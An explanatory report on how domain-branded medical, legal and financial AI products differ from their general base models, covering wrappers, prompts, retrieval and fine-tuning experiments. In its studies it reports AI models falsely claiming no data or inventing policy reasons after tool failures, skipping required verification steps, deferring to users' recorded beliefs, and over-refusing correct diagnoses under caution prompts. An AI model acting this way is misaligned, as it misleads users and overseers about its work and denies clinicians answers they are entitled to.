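# Do domain-branded AI products behave differently from the general models they are built on?

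## What a domain-branded product adds to a general model

A domain-branded AI product is software that a company names and sells for one field, such as medicine, law or finance, and that writes its answers with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Doctors use such products to look up guidelines, lawyers use them to find and check cases, and the tax preparer H&R Block offers one to its customers. The company usually builds the product on a general-purpose model, which its developer sells for any use, rather than training one from scratch. It adds instructions, a collection of documents, checks on the output and a specialist name to this base model. General-use software is built the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), found that most rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's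 Gemini.

Makers often present domain-branded products as safer than general models. Vishwanath and Oermann (2025) point out that clinical AI assistants have this reputation although outsiders have rarely measured their safety. Testing the claim requires checking whether a product fails less often than its own base model, and whether it fails less often than the best general model the user could choose instead. The two comparisons can give different answers because general models improve every few months and a product may still run on an older one.

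### One question on its way through a product

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 general models on Australian clinical rules. One question was how long, at minimum, preventive treatment should continue for an Aboriginal teenager after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The current national guideline sets a minimum of five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer. An older rule set ten years or until age 21. Epstein put the question directly to the models, but a doctor might just as well type it into a clinical product, which would pass it through several layers before returning an answer.

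The product first adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the maker places before every conversation. The maker might instruct the model to assume it is being used in an Australian clinic, to rely only on supplied documents, or to decline if those documents don't contain the answer. These instructions can change the length and tone of a reply, which country's rules it follows, and how readily the model declines. They can't give the model a rule it never learned unless the maker includes that rule in the prompt.

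Some products divide the work among several models. The legal start-up Harvey breaks a request into sub-tasks, selects a model for each and combines the results. The legal publisher LexisNexis has worked in a similar way. One of its executives said in VentureBeat's *Small models as paralegals* that a model from the French company Mistral would assess the user's query and other models would handle other parts of the task.

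The next layer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the product searches its document collection and passes the most relevant passages to the model along with the question. This layer could change many answers to questions of fact. Epstein asked every question twice, once alone and once with the governing clause attached. At least one answer was wrong in 791 pairs, and in 684 of those the model was wrong without the clause and right with it. But Epstein supplied the exact passage from which the answer key came, whereas a product has to find the passage itself and may find the wrong one. Epstein first wrote the key for the rheumatic fever question from a 2017 review, and so marked 19 models wrong for giving the five-year rule, which had been in force since 2020. A product with that review in its index, but not the newer guideline, would give its model the same outdated text.

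The base model then writes the answer. Without any documents, 18 of the 28 models got the corrected rheumatic fever question right and 8 gave the ten-year rule. Over all the scored questions, accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7% across models, so two products with identical additions could differ widely in accuracy just because they use different base models.

A product may filter the model's input, its output, or both. *Clinical GenAI tools require experts in the loop*, from Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the clinical reference work UpToDate, describes one check on whether the system should answer at all and another on whether the output contains hallucinations, meaning false statements or claims that the cited source does not support. A filter that only blocks can replace a wrong answer with a refusal, but it can also block a correct one.

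According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, the company goes further and claims that limiting its AI product to UpToDate's own content, with no access to the wider web, eliminates the chance of hallucination. That does not follow, because a model can misread a good passage. On one of Epstein's questions, 13 of 28 models answered that no exception applied, even though the clause they were given read "unless there are exceptional circumstances".

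The product may also add citations, which can be wrong even when the answer is right. If it gives the five-year rule but links to the 2017 review, the doctor gets correct advice with a source that contradicts it. Legal publishers emphasize their citation features. LexisNexis' *Lexis Plus AI Protege General AI Model Comparison* compares the citation checking in the company's own product with ChatGPT, which has no legal citation checking. The comparison is a vendor's account of which features exist and gives no error rates.

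Finally, the doctor reads the answer in an interface that includes warnings, links and a brand. Even without changing the answer, the interface may affect whether the doctor opens the source before acting.

The additions described so far make up the product's wrapper, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A maker can also fine-tune the model by training it further on material from one field. Fine-tuning changes the model's output even when it is given no instructions or documents, and a buyer cannot tell from the outside whether the maker has done it.

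### Three kinds of product

Some specialist products come from the model developers themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published at the product's launch in January, described a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own memory, custom instructions and connections to medical records and fitness apps. It credited more than 260 physicians with feedback on the model's answers but did not name the model. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which covers the July relaunch, says that free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, which are ordinary ChatGPT models. OpenAI does its health training on those models, so users who never open the health section benefit too. The specialist version mostly adds the user's own data. Early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on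 connected records there too, with permission. In a benchmark cited by Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. OpenAI also sells hospitals a separate version, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which runs on GPT-5 models, according to Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026).

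Start-ups without a model of their own build a wrapper around someone else's. One such company, based in Cyprus, makes Doctorina, a consultation service for patients, and has disclosed an unusual amount about it. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, list the OpenAI model behind each component. The reasoning model o3 conducts the consultation, GPT-5 writes the final recommendation, GPT-5 mini handles translation and follow-up, and o3-mini handles references. Doctorina therefore has no single base model, and the model that handles references is smaller and weaker than the one that questions the patient.

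The third kind comes from publishers that owned professional databases long before they offered chatbots. Thomson Reuters relaunched its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that its engineers add task orchestration, content from the legal databases Westlaw and Practical Law, verification layers and workflow controls (*Thomson Reuters, Anthropic + A Surprise Video*, 2026). Deep Research Verify checks whether a cited authority supports a given assertion. Bulk review of documents in tables runs on the company's own legal model, Thomson.

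Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, argues that the additions are what make the product trustworthy, because language models do not store current or verifiable knowledge of the law. *Rebuilding for the Agent Era* (Hron, 2026) reports that CoCounsel completed 76% of realistic multi-step legal tasks in the company's own tests. Without a result for Claude alone on the same tasks, the figure cannot show how much the additions contributed.

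### Base models that makers do not name

Vendors differ in how precisely they disclose the models they use. Thomson Reuters names the Claude family but not the version. LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+ with Protégé* names models from three developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the assistant's general mode, which is separate from its legal mode. Harvey's list of May 2026 covers model families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the software chooses among them automatically. For most users this happens "behind the scenes", so a lawyer can know the list without knowing which model wrote a particular answer. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) defends this arrangement because models have different strengths and a platform needs resilience. The arrangement also means that the product's behaviour can change under the same name, so a test result from spring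 may not describe what a firm is using in autumn.

Medical publishers have been less specific about which models they use. Elsevier's *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?* says that its clinical assistant pairs "multiple LLMs" with search engines, but doesn't name them. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* likewise describes multiple language models and more than 30 proprietary agents. OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for doctors, gives its models its own names. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* introduces Osler, Sackett, Snow and Darwin without mentioning an underlying general model. Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenEvidence, describes an ensemble of specialised models in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*. Neither account makes clear whether OpenEvidence trained these models from scratch or adapted existing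 ones.

The closest thing to a count of how many vendors withhold the name of their base model comes from veterinary medicine. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, Brundage (2026) searched the public documents of 71 commercial veterinary AI products for 25 items of information and found none of them for 45 products, about 63%. One item was model type, which a vendor could satisfy by stating only that the product used a language model, so the number of products whose base model is not named is probably higher. A single rater did the scoring, some of the products read X-rays and do not use language models, and vendors may disclose more under contract. No comparable count exists for human medicine, law or finance. For Australian general practice, the only evidence is the experience of Epstein, a practising doctor, that vendors rarely tell a clinic which model it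 is using. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, considers finding out part of a lawyer's due diligence and expects a reputable vendor to make it easy.

### Measuring the difference

The product effect is the failure rate of a product minus the failure rate of its base model on the same questions:

product effect = F(product) − F(base model)

The effect of the additions is the product's failure rate minus the base model's, so a negative value means that the additions reduced failures. When both systems answer every question, the failures they share cancel out, and the effect equals the number of questions that only the product failed minus the number that only the base model failed, divided by the total number of questions. This measures the combined effect of all the additions. To isolate the effect of one layer, an experimenter has to change one layer at a time.

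The result also depends on what counts as a failure. For the rheumatic fever question, "ten years" is a wrong answer. "Five years", with no mention of age 21, is a serious omission, because a patient who fell ill at 13 would stop treatment at 18 instead of 21. The five-year rule with a link to the 2017 review is an unsupported citation. Some studies count a refusal to answer as a failure and others do not. In Epstein's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of questions, so it made fewer confident errors than ten models that were more accurate overall. Overconfidence is giving a firm answer where the evidence does not support one. On five immunisation questions for which the guideline gives no directive, 82% of the models' answers gave one anyway.

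The other choice is the baseline, the system on the far side of the minus sign. Studies use four:

- **The bare base model**, which the tester reaches through the developer's programming interface, without search or added instructions. Only this baseline yields the product effect.
- **The base model with web search.** This tests whether a curated database beats the open web. All ten models that Epstein tried with live search improved, to between 84% and 95% accuracy, even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was out of date or foreign.
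- **The consumer chat app**, such as ChatGPT in a browser. It has a system prompt and search tools of its own, so it is a wrapper too, though a general one.
- **A newer general model**, often from a different developer. This is the comparison that matters to someone deciding what to open today.

Nkansah and colleagues used the last of these. In May 2026 they ran Doctorina, which used OpenAI models from 2025, on 150 invented patients. In August they gave the same cases to four newer general models with a one-line instruction to play a doctor. Doctorina named the correct diagnosis first in 82.0% of cases and the best general model, Kimi K3, did so in 78.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Doctorina on treatment plans. Nobody tested Doctorina's underlying models, o3 and GPT-5, alone on these patients. The wrapper may have made the older models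 perform as well as the newer ones, or the older models may have been nearly that good already. Nkansah and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the wrapper's contribution from that of the models.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a legal research product and four alternatives answer the same 200 questions.

| System (all figures invented) | Failures | Failure rate | Product's rate minus this rate |
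|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 30 | 15% | |
| Bare base model | 50 | 25% | −10 points |
| Base model with web search | 34 | 17% | −2 points |
| Consumer chat app | 32 | 16% | −1 point |
| Newer general model | 20 | 10% | +5 points |

The maker could truthfully advertise 40% fewer failures than the base model, and a critic could truthfully reply that the product fails 50% more often than a newer model. The evidence for the first difference is stronger. If the product failed 12 questions that the base model passed, and the base model failed 32 that the product passed, chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. Against the newer model the split might be 18 to 8, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in thirteen. If the maker does not name the base model, an outside tester can fill in only the rows for the product, the chat app and the newer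 model, and cannot measure the product effect.

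## Experiments that change only the instructions

The easiest way to specialise a general model is to write a system prompt for it. Researchers test the effect of the prompt by asking the same model the same questions under two sets of instructions. They have mostly written their own prompts or adapted those of general assistants, and have not used the prompt from a medical, legal or financial product. Their results show how instructions can change a model's behaviour, but a particular company's prompt may do better or worse.

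### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

Language models often answer a clinical question firmly even when the question leaves out something a doctor would need to know. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to prevent this on four models: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Afrasyab is a physician and founded the Swedish consultancy that paid for the work.

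The standard prompt, used for comparison, described the model as a clinical decision-support assistant and asked for an accurate and safe answer. The evidence-sufficiency prompt required a response in four labelled parts: the available evidence, the missing evidence, a judgment of whether the evidence was sufficient, and the answer. If the evidence was insufficient, the answer was not to give a definite diagnosis or treatment.

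Each model answered 300 items under both prompts, which made 1,200 pairs. Half of the items came from Real-POCQi, a set of questions that physicians had asked while caring for patients. The rest came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and MedRBench, a set of diagnostic cases. Afrasyab removed clinical details from most of the physicians' questions or made them vaguer, and took test results out of some of the diagnostic cases, so the right response was often to ask for more information.

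A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded every response for unsafe overconfidence. Afrasyab defines this as giving a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan despite insufficient or contradictory information, without clearly stating uncertainty or asking for the missing facts. With the new prompt, the overall rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The rate fell from 47.0% to 15.7% on Real-POCQi, from 34.7% to 14.8% on HealthBench and from 61.2% to 44.3% on MedRBench. In 348 pairs, only the standard prompt produced an overconfident answer; the reverse was true in 52. The models also asked for missing information in 63.8% of responses, up from 10.6%, and recommended potentially harmful treatment in 3.3%, down from 13.2%.

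To check whether the grader was simply rewarding headings such as "evidence missing", Afrasyab ran two more prompts with the same four headings on a subset of items. The standard prompt gave a rate of 46.7% on these items. The rate fell to 37.7% with the headings but no instruction to hold back, and to 22.9% with the full prompt. It rose to 79.8% when the headings came with an order to commit to a definite answer. So the grader was responding to content, and the instruction to hold back lowered the rate more than the headings did. A maker who wants a product to sound decisive could make overconfidence much worse with one instruction.

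The size of the improvement depends heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same 1,200 pairs by the same criteria and found a reduction of 13.1 points instead of 24.7. In a larger set of 3,534 responses, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano passed. Two physicians rated a sample blind and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed responses that they could judge. (Afrasyab discarded a third physician's ratings of that sample, which gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items.) In another sample of 120 responses, a majority of the physicians rated 6.7% "unsafe", while GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe. The prompt did reduce overconfidence, but perhaps by half as much as the headline figure, and from a much lower starting point.

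The effect nearly disappeared when the case was complete. On 164 such pairs, the rate fell from 64.0% to 57.3%, a change that chance could explain. Afrasyab thinks the prompt acts mainly when information is missing, because the instruction to hold back applies only then. Errors by GPT-5.4-nano may also help explain the small change. Afrasyab's definition does not count a firm answer to a complete case as overconfident, so the model was probably flagging many acceptable answers, which a prompt about missing evidence could not have fixed.

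Nor did the prompt leave complete cases alone. On 330 pairs of complete diagnostic cases, the models declined or deferred in 46.4% of responses, up from 12.7%, and gave the correct diagnosis in 50.3%, down from 80.3%. The overconfidence score counts an unnecessary refusal as safe, so it misses this loss entirely. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, standard prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, new prompt | Change in correct diagnoses, complete cases |
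|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |

If the four models counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points rather than 30, so Gemini must have supplied more than a quarter of the pairs. The exact losses are uncertain because a single model graded the diagnoses and no clinician checked its grades. Still, a developer who wrote this prompt for GPT-5.5 would improve the product with almost no loss, but later moving it to Gemini 3.5 Flash would make it withhold most of its diagnoses.

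### Rules meant to help everywhere

Evidence-sufficiency prompting targets one failure. A maker might also add general rules hoping to improve every answer, but these can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 30 cases from each of several tasks while varying the prompt.

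One task was to extract data, such as the details of an invoice, in a strict machine-readable format. With a minimal prompt, Qwen passed only 4 of 30 cases, mostly because it wrapped the data in other text. Generic rules at the end of the request raised its passes to 22, and a longer system prompt raised them to 30. Another task was to answer from a supplied document and cite it. The same generic rules cut Qwen's passes on this task from 26 to 9, and the longer system prompt cut them from 26 to 16. With the longer system prompt, Llama went from 0 to 28 passes on extraction and from 19 to 16 on document answers. The generic rules, however, raised its passes on document answers from 19 to 22.

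Commey suspected that the rules conflicted with the tasks, and wrote a version that explicitly preserved the required format and the restriction to the supplied source. Llama's document answers still dropped to 16. The automatic check looked for citation markers and expected words, so a response with correct content could fail for leaving out a marker. Thirty synthetic cases and two small models give little evidence of how often this happens in commercial products, but they show that a rule can be harmless to one model and reduce another's passes on the same task by two-thirds.

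In a test of larger models, rewording a general prompt without giving it a new aim changed behavior much less. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how models misuse facts remembered from earlier conversations, for example by siding with a user's recorded beliefs when the question calls for a neutral answer. The test ran five models on 50 samples of each type, using general assistant prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Under all three prompts, GPT-5.2 deferred to the user's beliefs in 58% of samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100%. Other failure rates differed between prompts by up to 12 percentage points, or six samples, in no consistent direction.

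Instructions about memory itself did change the results. A prompt to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced misuse, but it also made the models neglect memories that would have helped. An automated optimiser, working from examples of failures, produced a prompt with a better balance. This prompt instructed the model to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as fact. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick still deferred to users at high rates.

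### Telling a model that it is a doctor

The shortest specialist instruction assigns the model a profession. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the prompts of five medical language models, giving them the role of an emergency physician or an emergency nurse, and changed nothing else. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or go to emergency care. On the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, the emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points. On 201 routine cases, the same roles often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points.

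The roles made the models more likely to choose emergency care overall, which helps in a group with many suspected strokes but does harm among people with minor complaints. They seem to have changed the models' threshold for escalating more than their ability to tell urgent cases from routine ones. Even that threshold was hard to control, because adding "cautious" to the physician role made one model send more patients to emergency care than adding "bold" did, and the opposite happened in another model.

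A medical role also affects how an answer looks to clinicians. Three clinicians on the research team compared anonymised answers to patients' questions and rated their confidence in each choice. Among the choices they were at least 50% confident in, they judged the answer from a model given a medical role safer or more useful 77.5% of the time. They had so little confidence in their judgements of the models' triage reasoning that Abdullahi and colleagues could not calculate how far the clinicians agreed with each other.

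A lower threshold for escalation doesn't help on exam questions with one right answer, and on these questions giving the model a role has either made no difference to accuracy or reduced it. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy between seven medical roles, from medical student to expert. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that telling the model to answer as a practising physician did worse than every other prompt style across five small models. Phi-3 Mini scored 48.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, when asked directly and 26.5% in the physician role.

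*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a similar split outside medicine. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a minimal expert role and 66.3% with a long one. In another test, Mistral 7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 with no role but miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert. Roles improved format and tone, and a "safety monitor" role raised refusals on a set of adversarial requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, though they did not test that mechanism directly. In two models trained to reason at length, any role raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether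 or not it matched the question, so the gain did not come from the named expertise.

Most of these models are small or old, and the losses may be smaller in the models that current products use. But the results still matter for the comparison of Doctorina with newer general models, which were told in one line to play a doctor. That line may have made their answers better or worse, and it is a poor substitute for the detailed instructions of a clinical product.

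### Procedures in the prompt and procedures in a tool

Much professional work requires following a set process as well as reaching a correct conclusion. For example, a bank that accepts a business customer has to carry out certain checks and be able to prove that it did. A product's maker can describe those checks in the system prompt or build software that gives them to the model one at a time.

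*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared the two methods using the same written procedures, four open models and 13 kinds of business task. In the enforced version, a server released the next step only after the model reported on the current one. In the "know your business" task, the model vets a company with a set of verification tools. Schabert and Peters treated the procedure as skipped if the model called fewer than half of the required tools.

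| Model | Correct answers out of 90, procedure in prompt | Of these, procedure skipped | Correct answers out of 90, steps enforced | Of these, procedure skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

When the procedure was in the prompt, each model skipped most of the checks on 31% to 49% of its correct answers. The prompt worked better than enforcement for all four models if only the final answers counted. If the checks also had to be done, enforcement worked better for every model except DeepSeek. It increased the number of correct answers that followed the procedure for the other three, while DeepSeek's fell from 37 to 35.

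With enforcement, correct answers that skipped the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of runs to 0.2–0.3% across 12 of the tasks. Some of this drop follows from the design, because the server withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one. The measure is also lenient, since it records which tools a model called but not whether it called them in the right order or used what they returned. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often with enforcement than without.

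Enforcement also lowered the three larger models' overall accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 points and made each run cost two to three times as much. Performance fell most on tasks with many branches because the model could not look ahead. On video classification, the share of runs that were both correct and compliant dropped by 21.6 points on average.

Schabert and Peters rewrote informal procedures to include exact tool names, decision thresholds and rules for exceptions. Without any enforcement, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 60.8% to 82.6%. In early trials, just inserting formal keywords such as "MUST" had made almost no difference, so the gain probably came from the added detail. The rewrite also raised the share of correct answers that skipped the procedure from 0.3% to 5.1%, since the model could more often work out the result without running the checks once the rules were explicit.

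### Caution is easier to change than judgement

An instruction to be careful can make a model refuse more often without making it any better at choosing what to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects by giving 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

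d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of both.

The average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′, which depended mostly on the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open models.

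Gemini 3.5 Flash fits this pattern in Afrasyab's experiment, where it became more cautious about both complete and incomplete cases. GPT-5.5 does not, since it reduced its overconfidence by 19 points and lost almost no correct diagnoses. Evidently, some models told to be cautious can limit their caution to the cases that warrant it.

Instructions that encourage caution can also change how a model misreports a technical fault without making the report accurate. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes four models that used software tools to look up records. When a lookup failed under a neutral prompt, the models tended to report falsely that there was no data. When the prompt included a line about prioritising privacy and data security, all four more often invented a policy reason for not answering.

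Instructions can therefore correct failures of format, tone and caution, and to some extent procedure, if they address the specific failure and the model can follow them. They do little to improve weak judgement, and they make up for missing knowledge only when they supply it, as the rewritten procedures did for DeepSeek.

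## Experiments that add document search or specialist training

A system prompt rarely has room for a guideline library or a body of case law, so makers also add specialist knowledge through document search (retrieval) and further training (fine-tuning). Researchers can test retrieval by asking one model the same questions with and without the documents, and fine-tuning by comparing a model before and after the training.

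### How a document reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval system splits its documents into passages, often about a paragraph long, and a bad cut can separate a figure from the words that explain it. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public set of questions about company reports. The question asks how much cash a company's operations brought in during fiscal year 2023. Its passage contains a single table row with two figures, 5,641 and 9,108, and no column headings. The models had no way of knowing which figure belonged to 2023, and one picked the first while another picked the second.

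When a question arrives, the system searches for passages that resemble it. Many systems turn the question and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare them by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The score is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the passage and the question are about similar things, but not that the passage answers the question, is up to date or applies in the right country. On the rheumatic fever question, the 2017 review with the old ten-year rule would probably score about as well as the current guideline.

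The system then ranks the passages and gives the model only the top one or few. The model can therefore miss a useful passage ranked just below the cut-off and receive an irrelevant one ranked above it. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) describes irrelevant documents among the top-ranked results as a persistent problem.

Finally, the model has to interpret the passage correctly and determine how much to rely on it. It can fail at this step even when the passage is correct, as when nearly half of Epstein's models missed an exception in the clause they were given.

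Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often the search succeeds. Let r be the share of questions for which it finds a passage containing the answer. Let a₁ be the model's accuracy with such a passage, a₂ its accuracy with an unhelpful one, and a₀ its accuracy with no passage at all. If the search fails no more often on hard questions than on easy ones, accuracy with retrieval is

r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₂

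and this exceeds a₀ only if

r > (a₀ − a₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

A stronger base model needs a more reliable search before retrieval improves its score. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 70% alone, 95% with a good passage and 60% with a bad one improves with retrieval if the search succeeds on more than 29% of questions. A stronger hypothetical model that scores 90% alone, 97% with a good passage and 80% with a bad one improves only if the search succeeds on more than 59%.

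### When passages help and when they hurt

Epstein measured the best case by supplying the exact clause that settled each question. This corrected 684 of the 791 pairs containing an error. The other 107 include the pairs in which the model was wrong both times, so the clause turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 107 cases.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, used a real search to choose the passage. For each MedQA exam question, they searched the textbook *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine* for the paragraph with the highest cosine similarity and added it to the prompt. Depending on the model, accuracy changed by between −10.3 and +1.9 percentage points, and most models did worse. With six of the models, they also tried lower-ranked paragraphs. Rank made no significant difference to accuracy, so choosing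 paragraphs by their search scores did not find the ones that helped.

The two results are compatible because the models failed for different reasons. Epstein asked for specific Australian rules, many of which the models did not know. A typical MedQA question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, and the medicine behind it is in many textbooks and websites. A model that gets such a question wrong has often reasoned badly about the case, and a paragraph on a related disease won't fix its reasoning and may make a wrong option look more likely.

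Vishwanath and colleagues suspect that the textbook paragraphs act as distractions. In their main experiment, they added an irrelevant sentence to each question, using a medical term from one of the wrong answers. One question described a boy with bloody urine and asked which virus was responsible. In the added sentence, the patient joked that a mystery novel's plot was "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o treated the joke as a hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA. Across 29 models, sentences like this lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points, and sentences about someone else's illness lowered it by 1.3 to 17.9. Models that lost more accuracy to these sentences also tended to lose more to the textbook paragraphs, but the relationship explained less than a fifth of the variation between models, so distraction is at most part of the reason. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant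 information made no significant difference.

Out-of-place medical terms affected stronger models less. The eight commercial models lost 3.8 points on average, compared with 10.9 for the 18 general open models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most resistant. Those two were leading models in early 2025, and current leading models probably lose less. In Epstein's 2026 test, all ten models with live web search improved, although they had to find their own sources.

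A passage can also be relevant but wrong. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They asked each question alone, then with a document containing the answer, and then with copies of the document in which they had changed the answer by different amounts. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 60.8% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it used the document's answer 90.3% of the time. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus were 31.3% and 90.1%. Two products with the same search system but different underlying models could therefore differ greatly in how often they repeat errors from their document library.

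The models were more likely to adopt a document's error when it was small. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation, which the source gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and 30 mg when given the real page. When the dose on the page was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the dose was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. The models were also more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own. An outdated guideline can meet both conditions, since its figures are plausible and the model may be unsure of the current ones.

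The 249 drug questions came from UpToDate, the reference work to which Wolters Kluwer restricts its AI product. A restricted library makes a wrong passage less likely. Legal databases and data connectors such as Daloopa's, which supplies company figures, are built on the same reasoning. But restricting the library does not make the model any less likely to accept the errors that remain. Simply supplying more passages is not safe either. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents per question, the models followed the altered document less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

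### Comparing a specialist model with its own base

Developers fine-tune a model in several ways. In continued pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in documents from the field, such as medical papers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. All three start from an existing model, which is the right one to compare the result with. If a developer compares a medical version of Llama with GPT-4, the difference could come from the models' size, age or any other difference in how they were built.

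Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models from which their developers had trained them. For each question, they scored the medical model's answer as 1 if correct and 0 if not, did the same for the general model, and subtracted:

difference = average of (medical correct − general correct)

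This difference is the product effect with its sign reversed, because it counts successes rather than failures. Drawing 10,000 random resamples of the questions showed how much the difference could vary by chance. A medical model was counted as winning or losing on a question set only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

Jeong and colleagues also had to choose prompts fairly, because small changes in layout can alter a model's score, and a layout that suits one model may not suit another. They tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples and chose the best for each model. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. BioMistral-7B beat its base on 46.2% of the question sets and lost on none, though both it and its base scored fairly poorly. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to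 its base on 92.3%.

Jeong and colleagues then showed how a developer could reach the opposite conclusion by changing the way the comparison is run. In tests without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. The figure rose to 70.5% when the researchers chose the layout that suited the medical model, used it for both models and counted any difference as a win.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) added three more medical models and questions about real clinical notes, since exam questions may not capture what medical training is good for. With three worked examples, the medical models beat their general base models in 26.7% of these comparisons and lost in 56.7%. Two of them did much better without examples, with Clinical-Camel-70B winning on 87.5% of the question sets, Med42-v1-70B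 winning on 75%, and neither losing on any. Both were built on a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it might not reliably give usable answers without examples. Some of their advantage may therefore come from learning how to respond to a question, which any instruction training would have taught them.

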